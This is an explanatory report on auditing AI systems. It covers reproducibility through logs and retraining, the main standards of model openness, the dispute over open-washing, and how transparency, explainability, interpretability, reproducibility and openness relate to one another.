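Many companies use language models through another company's service, and the provider can change or withdraw a model at any time, after which auditors cannot rerun the original. *PromptResponse* (2026) cites an example from Chen and colleagues, who asked GPT-4 to tell prime numbers from composite ones. Its accuracy fell from 84% in March 2023 to 51% in June, although users still accessed it under the same name.

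A test run on a single day can also miss small changes. In Suzuki's study, Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash gave each prompt the same verdict in all five runs on a given day, but one or two verdicts differed between days.

Providers retire model versions on a few months' notice, while European manufacturers must keep technical documents for medical devices for at least 10 years, or 15 for implants. An auditor trying to rerun an assessment from six years ago will probably find that the model is no longer available. A company that runs an open-weight model itself can archive the weights and software, but Suzuki's results suggest it may also need the same type of graphics processor to reproduce a result.

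For these reasons, an auditor may have to rely on logs made at the time of the decision. If the lender used a language model, the log could record each application as the model received it, the model's version and settings, its full output, the time, and the decision that followed. The auditor could then establish what happened to an applicant on 3 March without rerunning the model.

Logs are sometimes better evidence than a rerun, even when the model still exists. If the model's output varies, a rerun may not reproduce the original output, which the log records. *LLM Non-Determinism in Deterministic Processes* (2026) argues that a controlled process does not need every run of the model to be deterministic, as long as the variation does not reach the process's official results. A lender could let the model word a summary differently each time, provided that fixed rules made the decision and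 the log kept the summary and the decision.

The check on the log can also be reproducible. Ozturk and Aydiner distinguish between a system that generates the same answer again and a record that gives the same result whenever someone verifies it. For example, software can compute a digital fingerprint of each record when it is made. If anyone edits the record later, its fingerprint will no longer match the original, and any auditor who has the original fingerprint can detect the change. That fingerprint must be stored where the lender cannot alter it. Even then, a match does not show that the lender logged every decision or that the logged answers were correct.

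Logs are a weaker substitute when an auditor wants to know how the system behaves now. Suzuki points out that stored outputs cannot show whether the system still produces them, or which later changes would alter them. Auditors also cannot use logs to test inputs that nobody tried at the time. For example, an auditor who suspects that the model used postcodes would want to change the postcode on old applications and run them again, which is impossible if the provider has withdrawn the model, even if the lender kept the log.

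### Repeating the training

Training is the hardest thing to repeat. It usually starts from random weights and goes through the data in random order, so a second team needs the same random choices as well as the same data, code and software. The team may also need a lot of computing power. The developer may not have released the code, which was one of the complaints in a 2020 dispute over Google's study of AI for breast screening.

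*RECLAIM* (Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues, 2026) measured how much reproducibility depends on the materials released with a paper. It asked four AI agents to reproduce one central result from each of 100 papers from NeurIPS 2025, a leading machine-learning conference. The result, the tolerance and the computing budget were set in advance. The best agent reproduced the result for 41% of the papers released with code, data and weights. The best rate fell to 27% when the weights were missing and the agent had to train the model, and to 15% when the code was missing.

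The comparison between groups is more informative than the rates, since an attempt may fail because of the agent rather than the paper. Failed runs used only 29% of their computing budget on average, and the most common mistake was to implement the method without checking any part of it against the paper's numbers. The agents also did not use the strongest models available. People have succeeded more often with less material, as Raff reproduced 162 of 255 papers in 2019 without using their authors' code. Still, reproduction was not easy even with complete materials.

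*Auditing Framework of ML Models Applied in Medicine* (Schwarz, 2025) describes an audit of a system that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, in intensive-care patients. Its developers, Moor and colleagues, had published their code in 2023 and intended all their results to be reproducible from start to finish. Schwarz followed their instructions with the same four hospital datasets.

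The table gives the results for the best of the four models. The first measure is the chance that the model ranks a patient with sepsis above one without it, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The alarm figures are for a setting that catches 80% of sepsis cases.

| Measure | Moor and colleagues | Schwarz |
|---|---|---|
| Ranking, same dataset as in training | 0.846 | 0.797 |
| Ranking, other datasets | 0.761 | 0.717 |
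| Alarms that were correct, same dataset | 42.0% | 39.4% |
| Alarms that were correct, other datasets | 31.8% | 28.3% |
| Warning time before sepsis, other datasets | 1.71 hours | No meaningful value |

Schwarz concluded that the audit had reproduced the magnitude of the first two measures and a similar ranking of the models. Whether that counts as success depends on how large a difference the auditor allows. On the other datasets, the ranking figure would pass with a limit of 0.05 but fail with a limit of 0.02. For a hospital, the difference would mean about 2.5 false alarms for every correct alarm instead of 2.1.

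Schwarz skipped some of the original tuning steps and suspects that this explains the gap. The gap therefore does not show that the original figures were wrong.

Many of the obstacles were mundane. The instructions did not specify the version of one essential software package, and the current version produced an error. Schwarz learned the right version only through an informal conversation. The hospital's newer graphics processor needed newer software, which required changes to the code. One of the simpler models failed to finish training properly on three of the four datasets, even after runs of nearly 14 days each. Access to one dataset required a reference from a practising intensive-care doctor.

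Secrecy caused none of these problems, and several of the original researchers' colleagues helped. The developers could have prevented some of the problems by recording every software version and asking someone outside the team to run the code before publication.

### When a wrong result is reproducible

The warning time failed differently, coming out as zero for all four models and all four datasets, whatever alarm threshold Schwarz set. In one patient's record, the published code had marked every hour as sepsis, including the hours before sepsis began. The original researchers' unpublished file marked only the seventh hour onwards, so Schwarz suspects an error in the published code. Anyone who runs that code in the same way will probably also get zero instead of the correct warning time.

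An auditor can easily mistake this consistency for accuracy. Suzuki's system produced the same 776 assessments on every rerun, but the study did not measure how many were correct. Similarly, the lender's mix-up of monthly and yearly income would give an applicant the same wrong score every time.

New data will not always reveal the mistake either. If other hospitals also gave asthma patients extra care, another team could replicate the pneumonia model's finding about asthma with its own patients, and the finding would be just as dangerous to act on.

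## Openness: who may obtain, study and change the system

A system is open to the extent that outsiders may obtain, study, use, change and share its components. The lender's points table is easy to follow and gives the same score every time, but it is closed if the lender never releases it.

A component is open only if outsiders can obtain it and are allowed to use it. In 2022 Stability AI offered its image generator Stable Diffusion through its own servers before releasing the weights, and the weights leaked 12 days later. A leak makes a model available but gives nobody permission to use it. Permission can also be partial. Anyone can download Meta's Llama models, but critics cited in *Open AI in the Wild* (2026) object that the licences restrict some uses and exclude competitors.

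In *Unbundling AI Openness*, Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma (2025) argue that calling a whole AI system "open" or "closed" is a mistake carried over from ordinary software, where openness mostly meant access to source code. An AI system has many components, and its developer can release some but not others.

| Component | What outsiders can do if they have it |
|---|---|
| Weights | Run the model on any input and train it further |
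| Training code | See how the developer built the model |
| Training data | Look for errors, bias, private information and leaked test questions |
| Evaluation code and data | Repeat the developer's tests |
| Documents | Learn what the model is for and where it fails |
| Licence | Do all of this lawfully |

Nobel and colleagues also count computing hardware, a chatbot's standing instructions, operating records and the people who build the system as components. An audit criterion should therefore name both the component and the permission, for example "anyone may download the evaluation code and publish results obtained with it".

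### The Open Source AI Definition

The Open Source Initiative (OSI), which maintains the standard definition of open-source software, released version 1.0 of its Open Source AI Definition in October 2024. Under this definition, anyone must be free to use the system for any purpose without asking, study how it works, modify it, and share it with or without changes. People can exercise these freedoms only if they have what OSI calls the preferred form for making modifications. For a machine-learning system, this has three parts:

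- **Parameters**, including the weights.
- **Code** for preparing the data, training the model and running it.
- **Data information**, detailed enough that "a skilled person can build a substantially equivalent system".

The developer must provide data information, which is a description of all the training data, including where they came from and how the developer selected, labelled and filtered them. *The Open Source AI Definition 1.0*, the Open Source Initiative's set of answers to common questions, divides training data into four classes. Developers must share data they may lawfully reshare. For data that are public or for sale, they must say where to get them. For data they cannot share, such as medical records, a detailed description is enough.

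OSI gives legal and practical reasons for this rule. Laws that let a hospital train a model on patient records often forbid it to share those records, and data in the public domain in one country may be under copyright in another. Requiring all the data would limit open-source AI to a niche of systems trained only on data that can be freely shared. OSI also argues that training data are not like source code, because people do not necessarily need the data to modify a finished model.

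The usual objection is that people cannot properly study a model without knowing what data it was trained on. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) argues that studying a model involves understanding its training data and procedures. OSI partly concedes this by describing open data as the best way to let users study a system. According to a presentation by the OSPO Alliance (2025), the Free Software Foundation, which campaigns for users' freedom to control their software, would call a system trained on secret medical data "nonfree", although using it might be ethically excusable. The presentation also includes the opposite complaint, that the definition asks for too much. People have made thousands of new versions of Llama without its training code, and none of the leading commercial releases met the definition.

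The disagreement depends on what openness is for. The weights are often enough for someone who wants to adapt a model, but an auditor needs to study it, so the objection is strong for audits. OSI suggests that another hospital could use a description of the data to build a dataset with the same structure from its own patients. That would let it replicate a finding but not reproduce the original model. The description also wouldn't help an auditor who suspects that the first hospital mislabelled some of its patients. OSI also sets no tolerance for "substantially equivalent", so two competent auditors could disagree about whether a rebuilt model is close enough.

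When volunteers tested the definition, five models passed, including EleutherAI's Pythia and the Allen Institute's OLMo. Llama 2, Grok, Phi-2 and Mixtral failed. BLOOM and two others would probably have passed with different licences. OSI says these results are not certifications and that it will not review individual systems, so auditors have to apply the definition themselves.

### The Model Openness Framework

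A system either meets OSI's definition or does not. *The Model Openness Framework* (White and colleagues, 2024) instead sets out three grades of openness, each including all the requirements of the one below it.

| Class | What the developer must release |
|---|---|
| III. Open Model | Architecture, final weights, technical report, test results, model card, and a data card summarising the training data |
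| II. Open Tooling | Everything in Class III, plus the code for training, running and testing the model, and the test data |
| I. Open Science | Everything in Class II, plus a research paper, the training data, the code that prepared them, and weights saved at intermediate stages of training |

The classes measure how complete a release is, while licensing is a separate pass-or-fail condition. If a developer releases every Class III component but forbids some uses of the weights, the release gets no class. Training data are an exception, since a Class I release can include them under any licence or none. An auditor could therefore inspect the data behind a Class I model but might not be free to republish them.

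White and colleagues also point out that developers often release weights under software licences that do not mention data. They recommend open-data licences, because weights are more like data than code. OSI takes no position on whether weights can be copyrighted, so the legal effect of some of these licences is uncertain.

The framework's classes do not match OSI's definition. OSI requires the data-preparation code, which the framework requires only for Class I, but OSI does not require all the data. A medical model trained on confidential records could therefore meet OSI's definition but reach no higher than Class II. If a contract requires an "open" model, the auditor needs to know which standard the parties meant.

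### From fully closed to fully open

*The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) describes six ways of releasing a system. The examples show how each developer first released its model.

| Level | What outsiders get | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Fully closed | At most an announcement and selected samples | DeepMind's Gopher |
| Staged | More of the system over time | OpenAI's GPT-2, in four sizes over nine months |
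| Hosted | Answers through the developer's website or app | Midjourney |
| Cloud or API | A connection for their own software, sometimes with further training | OpenAI's GPT-3 |
| Downloadable | The weights, but not every other component | Meta's OPT-175B |
| Fully open | Every component | BigScience's BLOOM |

This scale describes how people get access to a system more than what they may do with it, so it complements the other two standards. One of its levels, staged release, differs from the others because it describes how access changes over time. GPT-2, for example, was released in stages and ended up downloadable. An auditor who places a system on the scale should therefore give the date.

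At the hosted, cloud and downloadable levels, the developer can also limit access to people it has approved. This works better for a model on the developer's servers, where it can withdraw access, than for a download, which an approved user can share with others.

Some people may be unable to use even a fully open model. *Beyond Release* (2025), a later paper by Solaiman and co-authors, distinguishes release from access, which also depends on people's resources and on how usable and useful the components are. For example, a researcher with permission to download a huge model cannot check it without a computer that can run it, even though the model still counts as open.

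### What the European Open Source AI Index finds

The European Open Source AI Index is a public database of generative AI models, many of which their developers call open. Its founders, Dingemanse and Liesenfeld (2025), treat openness as a matter of degree and as a combination of features. The index's criteria include whether the data, weights and training code are available, whether the developer has documented them, and whether approved licences cover the whole project. It assesses the data and weights separately for the base model and the finished model that people use, because a company can release them for one and withhold them for the other.

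On 27 August 2026, the European Open Source AI Index listed 123 models, apparently from most to least open. Models from universities, research institutes and public projects were at the top, and many from the best-known companies were in the lower half.

| Position | Model | Developer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | YuLan | Gaoling School of Artificial Intelligence |
| 2 | Apertus | Swiss AI Initiative |
| 4 | OLMo | Allen Institute for AI |
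| 61 | GPT OSS | OpenAI |
| 66 | DeepSeek R1 | DeepSeek |
| 86 | Llama 4 | Meta |
| 96 | Mistral Large 3 | Mistral AI |
| 118 | Qwen | Alibaba |
| 122 | Grok 2 | xAI |
| 123 | Lumo | Proton |

Exact positions in the index deserve little weight. DeepSeek V3.2 was 28th in December 2025 and 74th eight months later, although the listed base model was the same both times. The index's results can also differ from those of other assessments. OSI's volunteers passed CrystalCoder, from the research group LLM360, but what appears to be the same model was 111th in the index.

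Other counts similarly show that developers who release a model's weights often disclose little else. In *What Carries Forward?*, Islam and Zaman (2026) scored 41 model releases on 24 indicators of how well developers had disclosed the initial training. The 27 open-weight releases met an average of 5.2 indicators, and none provided the training code. The 14 releases with substantial access to code and data averaged 16.1. This difference is partly built in, because Islam and Zaman used the availability of code and data both to form the groups and to score them. Their comparison over time does not have that problem. They compared each release with its predecessor in the same family and found that disclosure had fallen in 11 of 24 cases and risen in six.

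People have moved towards less open models. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) covers 2.2 billion downloads from Hugging Face, the main website for sharing AI models. Models with available training data received 79.3% of downloads in 2022 but about 39% in 2025.

### The dispute over "open-washing"

Critics use the term "open-washing" for marketing a system as open while withholding what people need to study or reuse it. Companies can profit from the label because it attracts customers and because some laws exempt open-source models from certain duties.

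Lumo, an AI assistant from the private email company Proton, is an extreme case. Proton advertised it as fully open source, but Dingemanse (2025) at first found nothing open about it. Proton replied that Lumo was not a model but a service built on open models, including OLMo. Dingemanse then found source code for the web and mobile apps, but not the standing instructions or the software that chose which model would answer. Proton's reply is a reasonable objection to ranking Lumo as a model, but it does not support its claim that Lumo was fully open source. Neither users nor auditors with only the public code could tell which model had answered a question.

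Mistral is a more disputed case. In December 2025 it released the weights of its Mistral 3 models but not the training data, and Liesenfeld (2025) accused it of open-washing for treating "open-weight" and "open-source" as the same thing. *Open AI in the Wild*, a study of an online forum for people who run models on their own computers, partly counters this criticism. The forum's users know they could never afford to retrain a large model, so they get little practical value from its full training materials and a lot from free weights.

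Both views can be right, because a release can be useful and still have a misleading label. Mistral could fix the label by saying "open-weight", a term Dingemanse reports it had previously adopted under pressure. An auditor should check the developer's actual claim, and if that claim was "open source", the usefulness of the weights does not justify it.

### Whether open release shares out power

In *Why "Open" AI Systems Are Actually Closed, and Why This Matters* (2024), David Widder, Meredith Whittaker and Sarah Myers West argue that nominally open AI is often closed in substance and that openness alone does not reduce the concentration of power. According to *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a developer that releases weights but keeps its data and computing power does not give others the capacity to produce or contest the model. *Open at the Edge, Captured at the Center*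 (2026) argues that even a fully open release does not let people take part meaningfully if a few firms hold the computers needed to train and run such models.

One reply is that control over open models has spread. Longpre and colleagues found that Google, Meta and OpenAI together had 40–60% of downloads before late 2022. Their share has since fallen sharply, while the share of developers outside the top 20 has risen from about 20% to more than half. Longpre and colleagues credited adapted models to the original developers, so the change is not just due to people repackaging Google's work. But downloads do not show who could afford to train a leading model from scratch, and Longpre and colleagues also see signs that power may be concentrating again around the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Qwen.

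Another reply is that open weights reduce dependence on any single supplier. Several cloud companies can offer the same open model and compete on price, and people can run smaller models on their own machines. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) cites evidence that open models compete with closed ones, since their market shares move with price and capability. This is a good answer for customers, who gain a choice of suppliers, but these customers still depend on the company that trained the model. Other writers accept the criticism and propose public computing infrastructure to address it.

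The lender could run an open-weight model on its own computers and still have no say in the data or design choices behind it. An auditor who finds that the model is open knows what people may do with its components, but not who controls the next version.

### What openness adds to an audit

Auditors can test a downloadable model without anyone's permission, and the developer cannot watch which questions they ask or cut off their access after a critical report. Auditors can also keep a copy of the exact version and control the software that runs it, as Suzuki did to find out why a model's answers varied.

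Openness also lets many people check the same system. Dingemanse and Liesenfeld recall a saying among programmers that "many eyeballs make all bugs shallow". Nobel and colleagues describe an investigation that found thousands of images of child sexual abuse in a widely used open dataset for training image generators. They cite it as a danger of open AI, but it also supports letting outsiders inspect datasets, because they could not have searched a secret one.

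The saying applies better to code and data than to weights, because people cannot read weights and have to test them instead. Solaiman adds that auditing requires technical skill and that few tools existed in 2023 for analysing very large datasets.

People may also never examine a model that is open to them. The Open Source Initiative's *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness* reports that about 200 models, or 0.01% of those on Hugging Face, account for nearly half of all downloads. If the lender published its scoring model there, it might find that nobody checked it.

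An open model also leaves the rest of the lender's system out of sight, including the software that mixed up monthly and yearly income.

### What openness costs

Criminals can download an open model as easily as auditors can. They built WormGPT, a tool for writing malware and fraudulent emails, on one such model, GPT-J. Users can also remove the safeguards from a downloaded model, and its developer cannot easily detect misuse on other people's computers. Attackers can sometimes get around a closed model's safeguards just by asking questions, but the developer can watch for this and suspend the account.

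A release is also practically irreversible. If a company finds a dangerous flaw in a model on its own servers, it can replace the model for everyone at once, but it cannot replace copies that people have already downloaded. Some people will install the corrected version, but others will keep the old one, perhaps because of the flaw.

Publishing training data exposes any personal information in it to everyone. The lender would have to remove borrowers' names before publishing its loan records, and even then someone might recognise a borrower from her income, debts and postcode. Withholding the data does not remove the risk, because researchers have recovered training examples, some containing personal information, from models' outputs.

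### Confidential access for vetted auditors

A developer can instead let approved auditors examine the system under a duty of confidentiality. They might work on the developer's premises or through a controlled connection. Solaiman notes that such a connection allows research while recording what users do. The developer can later withdraw access.

Access granted only to an auditor can cover more than an open release would. A lender could show an auditor its borrowers' records, internal emails and logs, none of which it could lawfully or sensibly publish. For audits, such access also largely resolves the dispute over medical data, because an auditor can inspect patients' records without anyone else receiving them.

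But far fewer people can examine the system. If the developer chooses them, it can favour lenient auditors or exclude its critics. A contract may also stop auditors from publishing what they find. These risks are smaller if a regulator chooses the auditors and sets the terms, but other researchers still cannot test the system to check whether the auditors missed something.

Confidential access makes a system easier to audit without making it open. The lender would fail a criterion that requires public release, however much it showed its auditor, but confidential access could satisfy a criterion that requires independent scrutiny.

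Developers can also combine the two approaches. There is a good case for publishing evaluation code and model cards, which usually carry little risk, while private records can go to the auditor alone. The hardest choice is whether to publish the weights of very capable models, because both the benefits of outside study and the harm from misuse may be large.

### A model with free weights and no documentation

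A company could post a language model's weights under a licence that lets anyone use, change and share them, but publish nothing else. Some real releases come close to this. Mistral 7B met only one of Islam and Zaman's 24 indicators, and all 41 releases met that one.

The model can accurately be called "open-weight" but not "open source". It is downloadable on Solaiman's scale, but it fails OSI's definition because the company has released neither the code nor the data information. It does not even reach Class III of the Model Openness Framework, which requires a technical report, test results, a model card and a data card.

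An auditor can still learn a good deal from a poorly documented model if its weights are available. The auditor can give it loan applications that differ only in their postcodes, look for features in its activations, and train it further to see whether its safeguards survive. A closed model with an excellent model card would allow much less of this.

If the model scores 95% on a public mathematics test, the auditor cannot tell from the weights alone how much of that score comes from having seen the questions in training. The auditor also cannot tell whether the company had the right to use the training data, or which uses the company had tested and ruled out. The licence lets a lender use the model to score loan applicants, but the lender would have to find out for itself whether the model is fit for that.

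## Which criteria depend on which, and whether they should be kept apart

Auditors could save a lot of work if meeting one criterion guaranteed meeting another. For example, if every open system were transparent, they would not need to check the documentation of a model that anyone can download. People make at least six claims of this kind about the five criteria, accountability and audits.

Claims about how these criteria depend on one another concern either sufficiency or necessity. Openness would be sufficient for transparency if every open system were transparent, and necessary for reproducibility if no closed system could be reproducible. One counterexample refutes either claim, though the claim may still hold for some people or some systems.

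### Accountability and transparency

NIST states that accountability presupposes transparency. This is presumably because a company is accountable only if someone can judge its conduct and impose consequences, and nobody can judge conduct they know nothing about. For example, if a lender hid its refusals from everyone, no regulator could fine it for discrimination.

COMPAS, a tool that predicts re-arrest, looks like a counterexample. Its developer kept the formula secret, but in 2016 journalists at ProPublica analysed its results. According to Verma and colleagues, the journalists found that it wrongly labelled Black defendants as high-risk about twice as often as white defendants. The developer disputed that it was biased. Wisconsin's Supreme Court still allowed courts to use the tool, but said that a score should not be the sole basis for a decision and must come with an account of its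 limitations.

The journalists got their information without any disclosure of how the tool worked. This is consistent with NIST's claim if the claim means that whoever judges a system needs relevant information from some source, but not if it means that the developer must reveal how the system works.

Transparency is not enough for accountability. In the German Marshall Fund's *AI Audit-Washing and Accountability*, Goodman and Trehu describe a civil rights audit that Facebook commissioned in 2018, which covered the company's policies rather than its algorithms. In their public final report in 2020, the auditors said that Facebook's choices had left the US election exposed to interference. But nothing obliged the company to act on the findings, and its chief operating officer said it would not make every change the auditors called for.

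### Openness and transparency

Openness arguably yields transparency, because a developer that releases a model's components makes information about the system available to anyone.

The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index (Wan et al.) partly supports this, since companies with open-weight models outscored the rest in every domain. But several other groups also scored above average, including companies that signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. These groups can overlap, and the index's 13 companies are too few to show how much of the difference comes from openness itself.

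A company can release a model's weights without being transparent about the model in other ways. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* lists ten companies that disclosed none of the key information about their models' environmental impact, such as energy use, carbon emissions and water use. The list includes Alibaba and DeepSeek, which both release weights. Nobody can work out from the weights how much electricity the training took, so outsiders can't know unless the company publishes it.

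Even releasing every component might not make a system transparent to a loan applicant, who would have to find the relevant facts in the code and data herself. Openness meets much of NIST's definition of transparency, which requires only that information be available, but less of ISO/IEC's, which requires that people receive the information.

Transparency does not require openness either. The lender could tell applicants, its regulator and its auditor everything they need to know without letting anyone download the model.

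### The formal argument about reproducibility and openness

Many scientists treat shared data as a precondition for reproducible results, since people cannot repeat work they cannot see. Baumgaertner, Devezer and colleagues (2018) test this idea with probability theory in *Openness and Reproducibility*.

They call a result reproduced when an experiment with new data supports it, which the National Academies would call replication. They use "auditability" to mean that someone can apply the original analysis to the original data and get the original result, which is close to what the Academies call reproducibility.

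Their example concerns the share of black ravens in a large population where every raven is black or white. Suppose one team decides in advance to observe ten ravens, and eight are black. Another team keeps going until it has seen two white ravens, by which time it has also seen eight black ones. If the true share of black ravens is π, the probabilities of these observations are:

First team: 45 × π⁸ × (1 − π)²

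Second team: 9 × π⁸ × (1 − π)²

The first team's ravens could have appeared in 45 different orders, and the second team's in only 9, because its last raven had to be white.

Each team estimates π by finding the value that makes its observations most probable. The 45 and the 9 do not depend on π, so both formulas peak at the same value. Taking logarithms and setting the slope to zero gives the same equation for both teams:

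8/π − 2/(1 − π) = 0, so π = 8/10

The second team reproduced the first team's estimate with a different stopping rule and probability model, so they didn't need to copy the original experiment exactly.

But the second team can't know it has reproduced the estimate unless it knows what the first team found. Baumgaertner and colleagues imagine two isolated labs that both begin with an estimate of 1/2, see two black ravens, and raise the estimate to 3/4. The labs agree, but neither knows it, so neither learns from the other. They call such a result reproducible only "in principle". If the first lab shares its work, the second can start from 3/4, and two more black ravens raise its estimate to 5/6. They call this accumulation of evidence epistemic reproducibility.

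This second kind requires some openness. The second lab needs to know the first lab's result and the relevant parts of its model, its analysis and the structure of its data. If the first lab also saw two ravens it could not classify, the second lab needs to know whether the first divided eight by ten or by twelve. It does not need the first lab's individual observations, because it will collect its own.

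Open data are not sufficient either. Baumgaertner and colleagues cite a project in which 29 research teams received the same data and question, but no instructions about which model to use. The teams' results differed widely.

A finding can therefore hold up elsewhere even if nobody publishes the original data. Another bank could study its own customers to confirm that debt predicts default. However, Baumgaertner and colleagues also conclude that people need the data to audit the original result. An auditor checking whether the lender's figures follow from its loans has to see the loan data.

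In both cases, only whoever does the checking needs the information. The lender could publish it or hand it over under a contract.

### The dispute over Google's breast-screening study

In 2020 McKinney and colleagues at Google reported in *Nature* that an AI system could outperform radiologists at breast cancer screening in some settings. They did not release the code, saying that it depended heavily on Google's internal tools and hardware and that their written description was detailed enough for others to replicate the work.

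Haibe-Kains, Adam and colleagues (2020), in *Transparency and reproducibility in artificial intelligence*, disagreed. The system combined three neural networks, and the description left out basic training settings for two of them. For one network, it omitted the learning rate (how much the weights change at each step), the method for adjusting the weights, and the number of passes through the data. It also omitted the settings for the random changes made to images during training, which can considerably affect performance.

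Haibe-Kains and colleagues argued that Google could have released the code even if it was hard to run elsewhere, perhaps with a few artificial examples to show how it processed images. They accepted that patients' records may have to stay private, but then they wanted Google to publish the model's predictions alongside the correct answers so that others could redo the statistics. They said that, at a minimum, some independent investigators should get access to the data and verify the analysis. They wrote that without such materials, the study became "a promotion of a closed technology".

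In a reply published alongside the criticism, McKinney and colleagues conceded the point about the settings and supplied them in an addendum. They defended the rest of their decisions:

- **Data.** Any researcher could apply for access to the larger of the two datasets, and another group had already published results on it. The other came from a US hospital system, which had agreed to share it only with a trusted party, so Google had no right to pass it on.
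- **Code.** Much of the work used software that Google had already released. Much of the rest moved data around and coordinated Google's computers, and was of little use to outsiders.
- **The model.** Regulators commonly treat such software as a medical device, and releasing it without oversight could harm patients. The weights might also reveal something about the private training data. Developers also need to be able to earn a return on medical technology.

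The critics were right that the original description was inadequate, as the addendum shows. They also have the stronger argument about code, because small details of how software handles data can change a result, and the AI agents that Salunkhe and colleagues tested reproduced far fewer papers when the code was missing.

Google's position on the data is more persuasive. A database that researchers must apply to use is not fully open, but it still lets others test the method. The second dataset is a harder problem because outsiders could not check the US results without it, however good the written description was.

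Most of Google's reasons for withholding the model are objections to releasing it publicly. An auditor who reruns it on old mammograms isn't using it to treat patients, and a contract can forbid the auditor from extracting private data or competing with Google. The proposal to give independent investigators access therefore addresses much of the reply, although the hospital system would also have to agree.

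### An auditor who reruns a system in confidence

Suppose the lender invites an auditor to its offices and provides the loan data, the code and a computer with the right software. The auditor retrains the model, and the new scores are within one point of the originals for 99% of applicants, which is the tolerance they had agreed on. The auditor leaves without copying anything.

The lender's result is reproducible because another party has obtained it again with the same materials and method, even though no outsider may download, change or share any part of the system. Reproducibility therefore does not require openness.

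Since nobody else can repeat the test, the report should at least state what the auditor reran, on what equipment and with what tolerance. Two separately appointed auditors would provide better evidence than one.

Openness doesn't guarantee reproducibility either, as Suzuki's tests of an open-weight model showed.

### Interpretability and explainability

The claim that interpretability yields explainability holds for people who can follow the model, because they can see the reasons for its outputs. An analyst who reads the lender's points table, for example, doesn't need a letter explaining the decision. The March 2025 draft of ISO/IEC's specification says that people can reach an interpretation directly from observation, without being told it, and its definition of explainability includes methods that enable this.

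A refused loan applicant might need an explanation of the decision. If the lender keeps the model's table secret, or if the table has 5,000 lines, the model could be interpretable to the analyst and still leave the applicant without an explanation. Even so, a lender that took the trouble could write her an accurate letter more easily than if the model were opaque.

The draft defines intrinsic interpretability as a property of a model and explainability as a property of a whole AI system, so an interpretable model does not guarantee an explainable system. Suppose the lender adds an opaque fraud filter that rejects some applications before they reach the points table. The table is still readable, but nobody can learn from it why the filter rejected an application.

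Rudin's work provides the main argument for the opposite claim, that explainability requires interpretability. She argues that explanations of opaque models can mislead people. If so, only an interpretable model can provide reasons that people should trust.

The claim is too strong, because counterfactuals can be exactly true of an opaque model, and anyone who can run the model can check them.

The ISO/IEC draft weakens the claim further because it accepts justifications as reasons. But if a contract requires a complete account of what drove each decision, a few counterfactuals will not be enough, and the lender may in practice need an interpretable model.

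Which criterion depends on which can also change with how the terms are defined. NIST uses "interpretability" for the meaning of a system's output, and says that describing why the system made a prediction can often address risks to interpretability. In that sense, explaining a prediction helps make a system interpretable, even though the explanation can't make a neural network's structure readable.

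### What an audit needs

An auditor may need all five criteria to see a system, understand it and test it repeatedly. Verma and colleagues call transparency and explainability critical factors in effective auditing, and they quote another review that adds reproducibility.

The journalists who investigated COMPAS had the scores and a record of what happened afterwards, which was enough to compare error rates. They did not need explanations of individual scores or a readable, downloadable model. They would have needed more access to audit the formula and show which parts of it caused the difference in error rates.

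The evidence auditors need therefore depends on which criterion they are checking. To check whether a chatbot gives dangerous advice in fewer than 1% of conversations, an auditor needs many conversations and a rule for judging them. The answers can vary from run to run, as long as the sample is large enough to estimate the rate. To check whether the lender's training is reproducible, the auditor needs the loan data and the code but no explanation of any score.

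The precondition for an audit is auditability, which even an opaque and closed system can have. If all five criteria were preconditions, no auditor could report that a system failed one of them.

An audit should meet a higher standard than the system it examines. Another competent auditor should be able to follow the same method and reach the same conclusions, and readers need to know what the auditor did. Goodman and Trehu fault the Facebook audit because it followed no predetermined standard that would let others replicate it or compare it with other audits.

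### Whether audits can replace disclosure and explanation

Goodman and Trehu argue that audits can "substitute for transparency and explainability". They doubt that publishing code or a list of a model's features tells people much about a complex system, and they do not think methods for explaining such systems are reliable enough for holding anyone to account. An auditor can investigate the system directly, without relying on what its developer chooses to disclose or explain.

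Testing by an auditor works well when people want to know whether a system meets a standard. Most loan applicants, for example, have neither the time nor the data to find out whether a lender's model discriminates. They can learn more from an auditor who tests thousands of applications than from a published copy of the code.

It works less well when someone needs information about her own case, such as why a lender refused her a loan or whether it recorded her debts correctly.

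An audit can give false assurance, which Goodman and Trehu call "audit-washing". They cite a privacy assessment Google submitted to a US regulator. It suggested perfect compliance, although courts had ruled against Google in several cases during the same period, including some that suggested it had broken wiretapping law. Such assessments measure a company against its own goals, while an audit should use standards set by someone else.

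People can accept an audit instead of some disclosures about the system, but only if they get enough information about the audit. The German Marshall Fund's paper groups the questions they need to ask under four headings: who conducted the audit, what it covered, why it was done, and how.

### How the five criteria relate

Each cell in the table shows how meeting the criterion on the left affects the criterion at the top. "Independent" means it has little or no direct effect.

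| | Transparency | Explainability | Interpretability | Reproducibility | Openness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Transparency** | — | Helpful: people learn what the system does and which data it uses | Independent | Necessary, but only towards whoever repeats the result | Helpful: documents make released components easier to study |
| **Explainability** | Helpful: reasons are part of what applicants need to know | — | Independent | Independent | Independent |
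| **Interpretability** | Helpful: a readable model is easier to describe accurately | Sufficient for the model's decisions, for people who can see and read it; helpful for others | — | Helpful: people can recalculate a simple score by hand | Independent |
| **Reproducibility** | Helpful: people can check published test results | Helpful: people can rerun the model to test an explanation | Independent | — | Independent |
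| **Openness** | Helpful: outsiders can find some facts for themselves | Helpful: outsiders can run their own explanation methods | Independent | Helpful: outsiders can get the materials | — |

Both of the stronger relations depend on who receives the information. The lender must tell the second team which data and settings it used, but it need not tell the public. An analyst can understand how a readable model reaches its decisions, but an applicant may not.

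Meeting the other criteria does not make a model interpretable. If a contract requires an interpretable model, the developer has to choose one at the start, because improving the documents, letters or licences later will not make an opaque model interpretable.

### Different ways of grouping the terms

Standards bodies and researchers still often merge the criteria, and they disagree about which word should cover the others.

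NIST merges these criteria least. It describes transparency, explainability and interpretability as distinct characteristics that support each other, although it discusses the last two under a single heading. Its list of characteristics of trustworthy AI includes reliability but not reproducibility or openness, and a system can perform reliably even if nobody outside the company can repeat its tests. An auditor who worked only from the list might never ask to have the tests rerun or check the licence.

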